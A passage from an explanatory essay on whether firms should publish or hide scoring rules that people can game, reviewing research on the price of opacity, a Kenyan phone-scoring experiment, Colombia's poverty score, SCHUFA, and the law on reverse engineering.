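Suppose the firm keeps the threshold at 7 but hides it, and applicants guess that it is 6.5. Those who start between 4.5 and 6.5 raise their scores only to 6.5. Those who start between 6.5 and 7 think they have already passed and do nothing. The firm rejects both groups, including every qualified applicant who started between 5 and 7.

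If applicants guess 7.5 instead, most of the qualified ones still pass, and some spend more than they need to. But the 50 who start between 5 and 5.5 think the threshold is out of reach and give up.

Guessing too low is therefore much worse for the firm than guessing too high. The firm would lose about one qualified applicant with a guess of 7.01, but all 200 with a guess of 6.99, because everyone who moved would stop just short of the threshold.

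Secrecy works perfectly in the opposite case, where nobody can learn or guess anything about the rule. Applicants don't know what to change, so they change nothing, and a hidden threshold of 5 sorts everyone correctly. They are also better off because they spend nothing. But if the threshold leaks, the firm again accepts 200 unqualified people.

| Real threshold | What applicants believe | Starting scores that pass | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
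|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 (published) | 5 and above | 0 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7 and above | 200 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 5.5 and above | 50 |
| 5 | nothing | 5 and above | 0 |
| 5 | 5 (leaked) | 3 and above | 200 |

The firm could even benefit from applicants' wrong guesses if it knew what they would be. If applicants always guessed half a point too low, it could set a hidden threshold of 5. Anyone who moved would stop at 4.5 and fail, and only people who started at 5 or above would pass. If they always guessed half a point too high, a hidden threshold of 6.5 would work equally well. But a firm that hides its rule seldom knows what people believe about it.

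### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) argue in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that people subject to a secret rule usually know something about it, because they compare results with friends or read advice online. In Germany, one project collected data from the public to try to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score.

They define the price of opacity as the error of a rule when people must guess it, minus its error when they know it:

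price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the firm's rule, *f̂* is the rule people believe it uses, and err is the share of wrong decisions after people respond to that belief. In the example with a hidden threshold of 7, hiding the rule raises the share of wrong decisions by 20 percentage points if applicants guess 6.5 and by 5 points if they guess 7.5.

A guess can be nearly right and still lead to many wrong decisions. Thresholds of 6.5 and 7 give different answers for only 50 of the 1,000 applicants, those who start between the two. But applicants who decide to move go only as far as they think they must, because going further takes more effort. They all end up at 6.5, in the range where the guess is wrong, so a guess that was wrong about 50 people leads to 200 wrong decisions.

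Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes because of secrecy would pass if they knew the rule, and fails because they have to guess it. Secrecy therefore raises the error rate by the share of applicants who are qualified and fail for this reason, minus the share who are unqualified and fail for it. The scores get worse when secrecy keeps out more qualified applicants than unqualified ones.

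The firm can therefore tell that hiding the rule must raise the error rate if doing so would change the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule makes wrong decisions about 5% of applicants, and hiding it would cause another 12% to fail. The published rule would have accepted any unqualified people in that 12% by mistake, so they make up at most 5% of all applicants. At least 7% of all applicants would then be qualified people who fail because the rule is hidden. Hiding the rule would add at least 7 percentage points of error and remove at most 5, so the error rate would rise by at least 2 points.

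Hiding the rule can also reduce errors. Suppose the firm in the example underestimates how far people will go to raise their scores and sets the threshold at 6. If it publishes the threshold, everyone from 4 upwards passes, including 100 unqualified people. If it hides the threshold and applicants guess 6.5, those between 4 and 4.5 give up, and wrong decisions fall from 100 to 50. Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy reduced errors in a simulation with a different mix of applicants, even when people could estimate the rule well.

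The price of opacity compares the same rule published and hidden, not the best published rule with the best secret one. For a hidden threshold of 7, the price of opacity is 20 points if applicants know nothing about the rule, but a firm that expected them to know nothing would have chosen 5 and made no mistakes. The result is bad news mainly for a firm that designs a rule as if people will know it and then keeps it secret for extra safety. Ghalme and colleagues call such a firm optimistic.

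They also prove that the difficulty disappears, at least in theory, if the firm knows how people's guesses depend on its rule. With enough data, the firm can then train a rule to suit those guesses, as in the example where applicants always guessed half a point too low.

### What happened with loan data

Ghalme and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated people with a single feature, who estimated the rule from examples of other people and the decisions those people received. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each person saw only a few examples. The increase shrank to about 30 points at around 100 examples and then stopped shrinking, even though people's estimates of the rule were almost perfect by then.

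In a related simulation, hiding the rule caused a loss of about 35 points roughly half the time and no loss the rest of the time. One would expect something like this from the threshold example, where a guess slightly below the real threshold is disastrous and a guess slightly above it does almost no harm.

Their main experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American company that arranges loans between individuals. The researchers trained a model on six features, including available credit, the percentage of the card limit in use and the length of the credit history. They counted an applicant as qualified if Prosper had given the request one of its better credit grades. An ordinary model was right about 84% of the time when no applicants changed their features, and a published strategy-robust model did about as well after simulated applicants responded to it.

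Hiding the strategy-robust model lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096, far more loan decisions than any borrower is likely to hear about. With 128 examples, some applicants changed their features in directions that seemed arbitrary. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough.

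An applicant who knows that her guess is uncertain could leave a margin for error, as the card thief did in the fraud example. In the threshold example, suppose applicants guess 6.9 and are willing to spend up to 0.2 more than they think necessary, as long as the total stays within 2. Everyone who starts between 5 and 6.9 now reaches 7. Only the ten or so people between 6.9 and 7 still fail, because they think they have already passed. The same margin wouldn't help people who guess 6.5.

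Ghalme and colleagues found much the same in the loan data. A margin equal to 10% of the most an applicant would spend closed most of the gap, but only after the applicant had seen about 1,000 examples. A margin of 1% was too small.

Secrecy did the most harm to applicants who knew least about the model. When applicants saw few examples of its decisions, the hidden model rejected about half of the qualified people the published version would have accepted. The researchers conclude that secrecy puts people with few social connections at a disadvantage, because they hear about fewer decisions.

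The researchers used a social network once run by Prosper to follow five of its users, assuming that each knew the results of her friends and their friends. One well-connected user guessed correctly that she would pass, and changed nothing. Another would also have passed without changing anything, but all except one of her contacts had been refused loans. Their refusals misled her into altering her features, and she failed. A third, with few contacts, could have made the changes she needed but thought they were beyond her reach. The second user had plenty of information, but it was unrepresentative, so having few contacts is only part of the problem.

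These results depend on how the researchers simulated the applicants. Nobody in the data changed a loan application in response to the model, unlike the participants in a later field experiment in Kenya. The experiment also used Prosper's own grades to judge who was qualified, so it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. And the data covered only requests that had attracted enough money from lenders, which leaves out many of the weakest applicants. How much hiding the rule worsened the scores here is therefore a poor guide to what a real lender would lose. But the scores got worse because people stop where they wrongly think the threshold is, and that reason doesn't depend on these details.

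### Telling people part of the rule

A firm can disclose its rule partially. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, consider a firm that discloses several possible rules and secretly uses one of them. The real rule must be on the list, and a regulator limits how vague the firm may be, for example by capping the number of rules. People are cautious and change their features only if that guarantees acceptance under every rule on the list.

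Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a company that says its coding interview will cover either algorithms or problem-solving, without saying which. Suppose the pass mark is 7, each point of improvement takes 1 unit of effort, and passing is worth 2 units of effort. Two candidates both score 6 in algorithms, but one scores 6.5 in problem-solving and the other scores 1.

If the company announces an algorithms test, both candidates study enough to gain one point and pass. If it says only that it will test one of the two subjects, the stronger candidate puts in 1.5 units of effort to reach the passing score of 7 in both. The weaker one would need 7 units to be sure of passing, so he doesn't study at all. When the company then gives the algorithms test, he fails with a 6. Both candidates started with the same algorithms score, but only one passes, because the company made them prepare for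 both subjects.

Vagueness of this kind can make a simple model behave like a more complicated one. A rule that adds up weighted features can only draw a straight boundary between acceptance and rejection, but when people have to satisfy several such rules at once, the region they aim for can have corners. Full disclosure leaves the firm with a single straight boundary. So does total secrecy, because cautious people who know nothing about the rule don't change their features. A limited list of rules can do better than either when a straight line doesn't separate qualified from unqualified people well.

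Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on artificial data designed so that no single straight boundary could sort it. A model that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time after people responded to it. A published rule designed to withstand gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Disclosing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and disclosing three raised it to 99.2%.

Hiding only the threshold has much less effect. If the firm in the threshold example says the threshold is between 6 and 7, cautious applicants all aim for 7, and the result is the same as if it had published 7. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this kind of vagueness is equivalent to making every change harder. It may help a firm whose rule is poorly chosen, but even with the best rule, the firm can't be more accurate than it could be if nobody gamed the rule.

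They also used American survey data to predict whether people in Alabama had jobs, and let the firm disclose a range for each weight instead of its exact value. Accuracy generally improved as they allowed wider ranges, then levelled off. Past that point the training process stopped using the extra width, which suggests that the best amount of vagueness was limited.

The vagueness had to be designed in from the start. When the researchers trained a model for full disclosure and blurred its weights afterwards, accuracy fell quickly to 50%, which was no better than chance because half the people in the data had jobs. This is a more extreme version of what happened to the optimistic firm, which hid a rule designed for people who knew it.

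Vagueness can force people to do extra work to prepare for every possibility. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure this as the average effort qualified people need to guarantee their acceptance. Adding another rule to the set of possible rules never lowers that effort. In the interview example, the stronger candidate put in 1.5 units of effort when 1 would have been enough. Other people could pass the real rule with a small change but don't try, because they can't be sure of passing all the others.

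But a firm that can be vague about its rule may also choose a less demanding one. In one set of simulations, the average cost first fell as the firm disclosed more possible rules, then rose moderately. On the artificial data with no straight boundary, publishing three possible rules was more accurate and less costly to qualified people than publishing a single one.

These benefits depend heavily on people being cautious. The weaker interview candidate could spend one point of effort studying algorithms. If the odds of an algorithms test were even, he would have a 50% chance of a reward worth 2 points, so he would break even on average. If he thought an algorithms test was slightly more likely, he would study for it, and pass if it came up. The first people to take the interview could also tell the others which subject came up, so the company would need to keep changing which subject it tests.

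The Alabama data doesn't test whether real people are so cautious. The simulation let people change their age and citizenship as freely as any other feature. The experiment is better evidence that the training method works than that a firm could use it on job applicants.

### Hiding whether a model has a defence

Secrecy looks more useful when everyone responding to a model is an attacker. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied attacks that make tiny changes to a picture so that a model misidentifies it. Some target models have a defence, such as extra training on altered pictures, and the attacker can practise on a surrogate model with or without a defence.

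Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks using 181 models and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attacks generally worked best when the surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks built with undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by an average of 2.5 percentage points, while those built with defended surrogates raised it by 8.1 points, or 3.2 times as much. On ImageNet, the increases were 1.7 and 4.0 points.

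Fenaux and colleagues found that a company gained very little by hiding whether its model had a defence. They compared a game in which the attacker knows the company's choice with one in which he doesn't, assuming that both sides play as well as possible. In the attacks where knowing the choice helped at all, the attacker gained an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. Across all nine attacks, the average gains were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gains were zero and 0.18 points.

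The figures for one attack on ImageNet show why. They give the target's error rate under attack.

| | Target without a defence | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate without a defence | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company openly uses a defended model, the attacker practises on a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If it hides its choice, a sensible attacker will still expect a defence, since the company would risk an error rate of 58.16% without one. He will use a defended surrogate most of the time anyway, so disclosing the defence mostly confirms what he would have guessed.

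The company can gain a little by being unpredictable. If it uses an undefended model about 21.5% of the time, the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker chooses, so openness gives the attacker 0.34 points. Fenaux and colleagues assume that an open company must commit to one type of model, but the company in this example could announce the 21.5% and lose nothing if it hid which model would handle each picture. Its method would be public and only the random choice secret, much as Kerckhoffs wanted for a cipher and its key.

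Secrecy protects more against an attacker who doesn't consider that the model may be defended. Fenaux and colleagues point out that researchers have usually tested such attacks only with undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who did the same would achieve an error rate of 16.89% against a defended model, compared with 29.47% for one who could use either type of surrogate. They are right that hiding a defence can help in their game, but the gain is small unless the attacker makes a poor guess.

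The study also concerns pictures, and the secret in it is a single yes-or-no fact. A thief would learn much more from the exact weights of a fraud score than from the fact that the score has some form of defence.

### When honest people don't respond

The picture attacks differ from the loan experiments in that no honest person in Fenaux and colleagues' game needs to know anything about the model, so secrecy can't cause a qualified applicant to fail. But in the threshold example, publishing a threshold of 7 works only because qualified people respond to it.

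Suppose unqualified applicants game the threshold as before, but qualified ones leave their scores alone, perhaps because they don't know there is a rule. Then no published threshold gives fewer than 200 wrong decisions. If the firm publishes a threshold of 7, it rejects the 200 qualified people between 5 and 7. If it publishes 5, it accepts 200 unqualified people. If it publishes 6, it rejects 100 qualified people and accepts 100 unqualified ones.

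A hidden threshold of 5 can't do worse than that, whatever the unqualified applicants guess. If they guess below 5, those who move fall short and the firm makes no mistakes. If they guess 5.5, those who start between 3.5 and 5 get through, and the firm makes 150 mistakes. It makes 200 only if they guess exactly 5.

A shop's fraud filter is closer to this case than to the loan experiments. Honest customers rarely plan their orders around a fraud score, and most have probably never heard of one, but thieves have a strong reason to. Borrowers often respond to credit scores, and some take advice on how to raise them. A lender that sets a higher cutoff because it expects borrowers to raise their scores needs honest borrowers to know roughly what the cutoff is.

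## What happened when scoring rules became known?

Ghalme and colleagues had to simulate how borrowers would respond to a loan model. In Kenya, three economists paid real people according to a score and randomly chose who saw the formula. Other scoring rules have become known through official disclosure, published code or a leak. Those cases involve more people and more money, but they are harder to interpret because once everyone can read a rule, no uninformed group is left for comparison.

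### Paid to look like a high earner

In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a digital lender. Such lenders typically score applicants by how they use their phones. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out how one lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and which apps people opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants each week according to what the app predicted about them.

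In some weeks participants used their phones as usual. In others, the researchers paid them to change one behaviour, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app judged that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income or above-average intelligence.

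The experiment randomly assigned each participant a characteristic to imitate and a type of payment formula, and randomly determined whether she saw the formula. Those who didn't see it knew only the characteristic and the maximum payment. The others got the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made. After seeing a formula for a characteristic, a participant never got a hidden formula for the same characteristic.

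Making extra calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so this was gaming rather than improvement. The researchers already knew each participant's real characteristics from a survey and the first week of phone use, so they could compare what the formula paid with what they had wanted to pay.

### How hard it was to fake each behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. Changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs ½*c*Δ², where *c* describes how hard the behaviour is to change. For outgoing texts, *c* was about 0.035 when measured in cents. Sending ten extra texts in a week therefore cost a typical participant the equivalent of 1.75 cents in money and trouble, and sending 20 extra cost 7 cents.

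Someone who earns *β* cents per text will send more texts until the cost of sending another equals *β*, which happens when Δ = *β*/*c*. The last column of the table applies this formula to a payment of one cent per text.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Weekly change for one cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
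| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Most of these results are unsurprising. Texts cost less than calls, and a participant needs someone else's help to receive a call. Averages are hard to manipulate because a person has to change many calls to shift them. Surprisingly, texts received were almost as easy to manipulate as texts sent, perhaps because a text often gets a reply.

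The individual estimates are rough. In a more direct calculation, each cent of payment produced 24.5 extra outgoing texts, with a standard error of 16.1, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. But people clearly responded to the payments overall, though less to penalties, and doubling a payment roughly doubled the response, as assumed in the model.

Participants also differed in how easily they could game the formula. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from differences the survey didn't measure.

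### Fitting a formula to the behaviour it will cause

Ordinary scoring formulas are fitted to past behaviour, on the assumption that it won't change once money depends on it. Björkegren and colleagues instead fitted their strategy-robust formulas to the behaviour they expected once people knew the weights.

Suppose a person's natural behaviour is a list of numbers *x* (calls made, texts sent and so on), the formula's weights are *β*, and *C* is a table of the costs of changing each behaviour. The table can also record whether changing one behaviour makes another easier to change. The person will then change her behaviour from *x* to

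*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*

If the behaviours don't affect each other's costs, *C*⁻¹*β* is each weight divided by its own cost, as in the table above. The researchers used this simpler version. They noticed some side effects, such as people sending more texts when they earned money for missed incoming calls, possibly to ask friends to ring them, but couldn't measure most of these effects accurately enough to use.

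The estimator chooses the weights *β* and a constant *α* to make the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*·(*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*)]²

as small as possible, where *y* is the payment that the researchers want the person to get. An ordinary regression minimises the same expression without *C*⁻¹*β*. The weights now appear twice, because they determine the payment for each behaviour and also how much people change it.

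The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners in the sample sent fewer texts. Dividing by the cost of 0.035 gives an expected response of about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents, which reduces the expected response to about three fewer texts. It also ignored incoming texts, which the standard formula rewarded, and added a small deduction for evening texts. Outgoing calls are harder to fake, and their weight fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

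Gaming wouldn't matter much if everyone did it equally. Suppose two people normally make 20 calls a week and should get the same payment. If both make five extra calls, the researchers can lower the constant *α* and pay both correctly. If one makes ten extra and the other none, no constant is right for both. The estimator therefore reduces the weights on behaviours that some people can change much more easily than others. In the Kenyan data, these were generally also the behaviours easiest to change on average.

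Gaming sometimes even makes a feature more informative. If high earners found it easier to make extra calls, the extra calls would be evidence of a high income, and the estimator could give calls more weight. This case is unusual, but it means a feature isn't useless just because people can manipulate it.

The researchers also compared their strategy-robust formula with the common practice of keeping a formula secret and refitting it whenever people learn to game it. In a simulation with three features, half the people could manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. A standard formula's average squared error rose from 0.25 on the original data to about 4,200 once people responded to it. Refitting it to the new behaviour moved most of the weight to other features, but people then gamed those, and the error was still about 1,500. A second refit returned the formula to roughly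 its original weights, and the error to about 4,200. The strategy-robust formula did much worse than the standard one on the original data, with an error of 7.3, but its error was 6.9 after people responded.

The researchers chose those numbers to show how badly refitting can fail. When they simulated refitting with the costs they had measured in Kenya, it did nearly as well as their method after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the formula eventually became less accurate than before any refitting.

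### What happened when participants saw the formula

Björkegren and colleagues measured error as the typical dollar gap between what the formula paid a person and what they had wanted to pay her. They took the square root of the average squared gap, so large mistakes count for more than small ones. These results are for all the characteristics together.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
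| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The paper's figure for the strategy-robust formula is a 9.3% increase, with a standard error of 4.2 points, but this is the error of the robust formula when shown relative to that of the standard formula when hidden. This is the right comparison for a company that now uses a secret standard formula and is considering replacing it with a published robust one. Showing the strategy-robust formula instead of hiding it raised its error by about 11%.

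An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), also gave 23% for the standard formula but about 8% for the other figure. The four errors in the table appear unchanged in the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

When participants could see the formulas, the strategy-robust ones were 11% more accurate than the standard ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). When the formulas were hidden, the difference was only 2% and could easily have arisen by chance. A company sure of keeping its formula secret would therefore have gained little from the new method. Using it anyway would have done little harm, since the robust version was only $0.08 less accurate in weeks without any incentive to game the formula.

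Secrecy helped both types of formula, so the price of opacity was negative, whereas Ghalme and colleagues found it positive for their simulated borrowers. One reason is that the Kenyan formula, unlike their loan model, had no threshold that qualified people could misjudge, and nobody had to change their behaviour to be paid correctly.

Another reason is that participants who couldn't see the formula guessed badly. Across all the characteristics, 61% of their estimated responses were in the wrong direction. When asked to look like high earners, they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, though both changes were small enough to be chance. Among people who saw the formula, 75% of responses were in the direction it rewarded. It isn't obvious that sending fewer texts makes someone look rich, so secrecy gave real protection. It would give less protection to an obvious feature like late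 payments.

The researchers' model, estimated from the earlier weeks, predicted that the strategy-robust formulas would have an error of $4.02 once people saw them, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard formulas, it predicted an error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage a lot of gaming, so the difficulty of gaming may not need to be measured very precisely.

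This matters because few companies would spend months paying people to change their behaviour. The researchers also asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to different payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in a simulation where people could see the formula used to predict income, a formula based on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard formula. Using the measured costs reduced the error to $3.59. The guesses made no difference when predicting intelligence.

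One of the online workers wrote that if the study paid two cents for each second of a call that cost four cents a minute, he would call a friend and leave the line open all day.

### How far the Kenyan results can be trusted

The experiment randomised what people saw, and the researchers published their plan in advance in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. They expected about 1,200 participants but later recruited more because their budget grew. They had planned to test characteristics that were easy to explain and that phone use could predict well. During the study, they also began to favour characteristics for which the standard and strategy-robust formulas differed enough to compare.

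That was a sensible way to learn which formula worked better, but it probably exaggerates the average difference between them. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to select formulas that are especially easy to game, so the effect of disclosing an ordinary formula may be smaller than 23%.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the comparison without participants who had already earned money for changing one of the behaviours in the formula, since that might have taught them how to game it. Errors for people who saw the formula hardly changed, at $4.68 for the standard version and $4.11 for the robust one, but errors for people who didn't see it rose to $5.12 and $4.41. In this smaller group, then, showing people either formula didn't make it less accurate.

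The $5.12 figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of $0.45, and it is oddly high. The smaller group includes 1,155 of the original 1,344 weekly results from people who hadn't seen the formula. If both figures were simple averages over those results, the error could have risen from $3.78 to no more than about $4.08, even if the formula had paid everyone left out exactly the right amount. So the calculation must give a lot of weight to some small groups of participants, or the table contains a mistake. Either way, the finding that robust formulas do better once people have seen them looks fairly solid, but the estimate of how much disclosure costs looks less so.

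In the results for income alone, some formulas had little accuracy to lose. Disclosure raised the standard formula's error from $3.55 to $3.68 and slightly lowered the robust one's, but each group had fewer than a hundred weekly results, so both changes could be chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate. The researchers blame this on a small sample of fairly similar people whom they observed only briefly.

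Participants also had little reason to try hard. The maximum payment was $10, but under the formula quoted earlier, 20 extra calls in a week earned only about ten cents. The average weekly payment was between $3 and $4, not far below the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, and participants didn't have to pay it back. But with a real loan, an applicant just below the lender's threshold might get the whole amount by making a few extra calls, so she could have a much stronger reason to game the score.

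The formulas were linear and had at most three features, partly so that people could read them on small screens. Participants who saw a formula also got a calculator. Most companies give less help than that, although FICO offers borrowers something similar. A company that published a formula with a hundred features might see less gaming, because few people would work through it.

The experiment probably overstates the protection secrecy gives for another reason. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the characteristic changed from one challenge to the next, so people had little time to work out a hidden formula or compare results with friends. A lender may use one formula for years, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed only several months.

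### Colombia's poverty score

The Colombian government scored households on their living conditions and used the scores to decide who qualified for social programmes, including subsidised health insurance. Local officials organised the interviews that produced the scores, and in the late 1990s they also got the scoring formula.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after officials learned the formula, an unusually large number of households began to score just below the cut-off for benefits. Without manipulation, roughly equal numbers should have scored just below and just above it. According to Björkegren and colleagues, this manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

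The formula wasn't withheld from a randomly chosen group of towns, so the timing alone can't prove that disclosure caused the change. Elections gave local politicians another reason to help voters qualify, and Camacho and Conover found signs of manipulation around elections before the formula was released. But growing poverty or a general increase in favouritism would probably lower scores across a wide range, and would not cluster them on one side of a single number. To produce that clustering, someone had to know how each answer affected the total.

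The Colombian officials who had the formula also controlled the data, so they could have a different answer written down, whereas a borrower who wants a better credit score has to persuade her bank to report something different. Some families also seem to have gamed the interviews. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding possessions and of households borrowing and lending children. Giving families the formula but checking the interviews independently might have had a very different result.

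People can also game a poverty score without knowing the formula. In Indonesia, researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. Björkegren and colleagues report that in a later survey, people understated how many they owned by 16%, apparently because they guessed that owning an expensive television might count against them.

### A credit score that the public tried to reconstruct

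SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, refused for years to reveal how it calculated its scores. In 2018 two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, started a project called OpenSCHUFA. They asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate copies, hoping to collect enough to work out the formula.

The project did not recover SCHUFA's scoring algorithm. Volunteers could supply only their own records, and they were unlikely to be typical of the people SCHUFA scores. The project made public a collection of records and some apparent anomalies in them, which are useful for finding unfair treatment but of little help to someone trying to game a score.

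SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score, after court rulings on credit scoring increased the pressure on it to explain itself. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for 12 criteria. Consumers can see how many points they get for each, which tells them far more than a list of general categories would. The data SCHUFA used to choose the points and each lender's threshold for approving a loan can still be secret.

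Nobody appears to have measured whether people manipulate SCHUFA's new score more than the old one. Default rates would be hard to interpret, because SCHUFA changed the formula and disclosed it at the same time. If more borrowers with high scores defaulted, the cause could be manipulation of the published criteria, a recession, or a score that predicts less well because it uses only 12 criteria. Separating these explanations would require something like the Kenyan experiment, in which some people saw the formula and others were scored by the same formula without seeing it.

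### Published code and leaked documents

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chose which posts to show users. The code showed how the system selected possible posts, predicted what a user would do with each one, and combined the predictions into a score. Twitter also published a set of weights for the predictions, in which the estimated chance that a user would reply to a post counted 27 times as much as the estimated chance of a like. It did not release the prediction models' training data or internal weights, so outsiders could learn that replies counted heavily but could not calculate a particular post's score.

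Anyone who read the published code had a reason to write posts that provoke replies. But in July 2023 the company started paying some users a share of the revenue from ads shown among the replies to their posts. If provocative posts became more common that year, the payments would explain the increase at least as well as the code, and the payments were much easier to understand.

In 2026 X published code for a newer system, in which a large neural network uses each user's past behaviour to predict what they will do next. It has far fewer hand-written rules. Code for such a system can show what the network predicts and how the predictions are combined, but a post's score depends mostly on the network's learned weights and the user's history. The 2023 release was therefore probably more useful to manipulators, even though it was incomplete.

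The Google documents that became public in May 2024 revealed even less. They were internal technical documentation, posted online by accident, that described about 14,000 attributes, or pieces of information that Google's systems could store about pages, websites and searches. The attributes included data about clicks and a measure of a whole site's authority, both of which search marketers had long suspected Google of using. The documents didn't give the weights, and for many attributes they didn't show whether Google used them to rank pages. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

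A website owner could learn from the leak which features to test, but not how much any of them mattered. Some features, such as clicks from real searchers, are also expensive to fake on a large scale. No one seems to have reliably measured whether manipulation increased after the X releases or the Google leak. Simply comparing search results from before and after the leak wouldn't settle the question, because Google had introduced a major ranking update and new spam policies only two months earlier.

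## Can a ban on reverse engineering be enforced?

OpenSCHUFA's volunteers and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards both tried to work out a secret scoring rule. To stop people like these, a company has to find them and have a legal claim that covers what they did. The main possible claims are breach of contract, theft of a trade secret and unauthorised access to a computer.

### Holding customers to their contract

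If a shop uses Sift's fraud scores to build a competing product, Sift can stop supplying the shop and sue it for damages. But the contract doesn't bind card thieves or a rival who buys the shop's stored scores, though Sift could sue the shop for selling the scores.

American courts have enforced such bans against known customers. World Programming, a British company, bought licences for a cheap edition of SAS Institute's statistics software. It ran the software, studied how it behaved, and wrote a program that gave the same results, without seeing SAS's source code. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that this broke the licence's ban on reverse engineering, rejecting the company's argument that the ban covered only attempts to recover the source code. World Programming owed about $79 million after the damages were tripled under North Carolina law.

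The same conduct was lawful in Europe. Article 5(3) of Directive 2009/24/EC lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test it while running it, and Article 8 voids contract terms that take this right away. The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of these rules to World Programming in 2012, and in 2018 an English judge refused to enforce the American judgment.

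But the European right in Article 5(3) belongs to people who have a copy of the program. A shop that sends queries to Sift's servers doesn't have one, so the right may not cover it. A ban on reverse engineering could therefore be stronger for an online scoring service than for software on the customer's own computer.

Terms of use are weaker when the information is public. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop Bright Data, a company that collects web data, from gathering public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. In May another judge dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, partly because X was claiming something like a copyright in posts that belonged to its users. A seller of private scores has a better case than Meta or X did, because nobody can get the scores without an account.

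Companies usually enforce these bans by closing the violator's account, which they can do without going to court or proving losses. A lender that relies on a credit score for every application has good reason to fear losing its account, but someone who can open another in ten minutes does not.

Bans on manipulation also depend on who agreed to them. A borrower has usually made no promise to the score's maker about her card balance, so a lender who feels cheated would have to show fraud. Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1014) makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's lending decision. A borrower who pays down her card before the reporting date makes no false statement, even with money borrowed for a week, unless the application asks about that debt and she hides it.

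### When copying is theft of a trade secret

A scoring formula can be a trade secret under US federal law if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3)). A contract clause banning reverse engineering helps show that the owner took such measures, so it may be worth having even if the owner never sues anyone for breaking it.

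However, the law punishes only people who get the secret by improper means, or who acquire or use it when they should know that someone else got it that way. Section 1839(6) counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper, and expressly excludes reverse engineering. Article 3 of the EU's Directive 2016/943 also permits people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. But those who rely on lawful possession must have no valid duty to refrain from acquiring the secret, and a contractual ban can create that duty.

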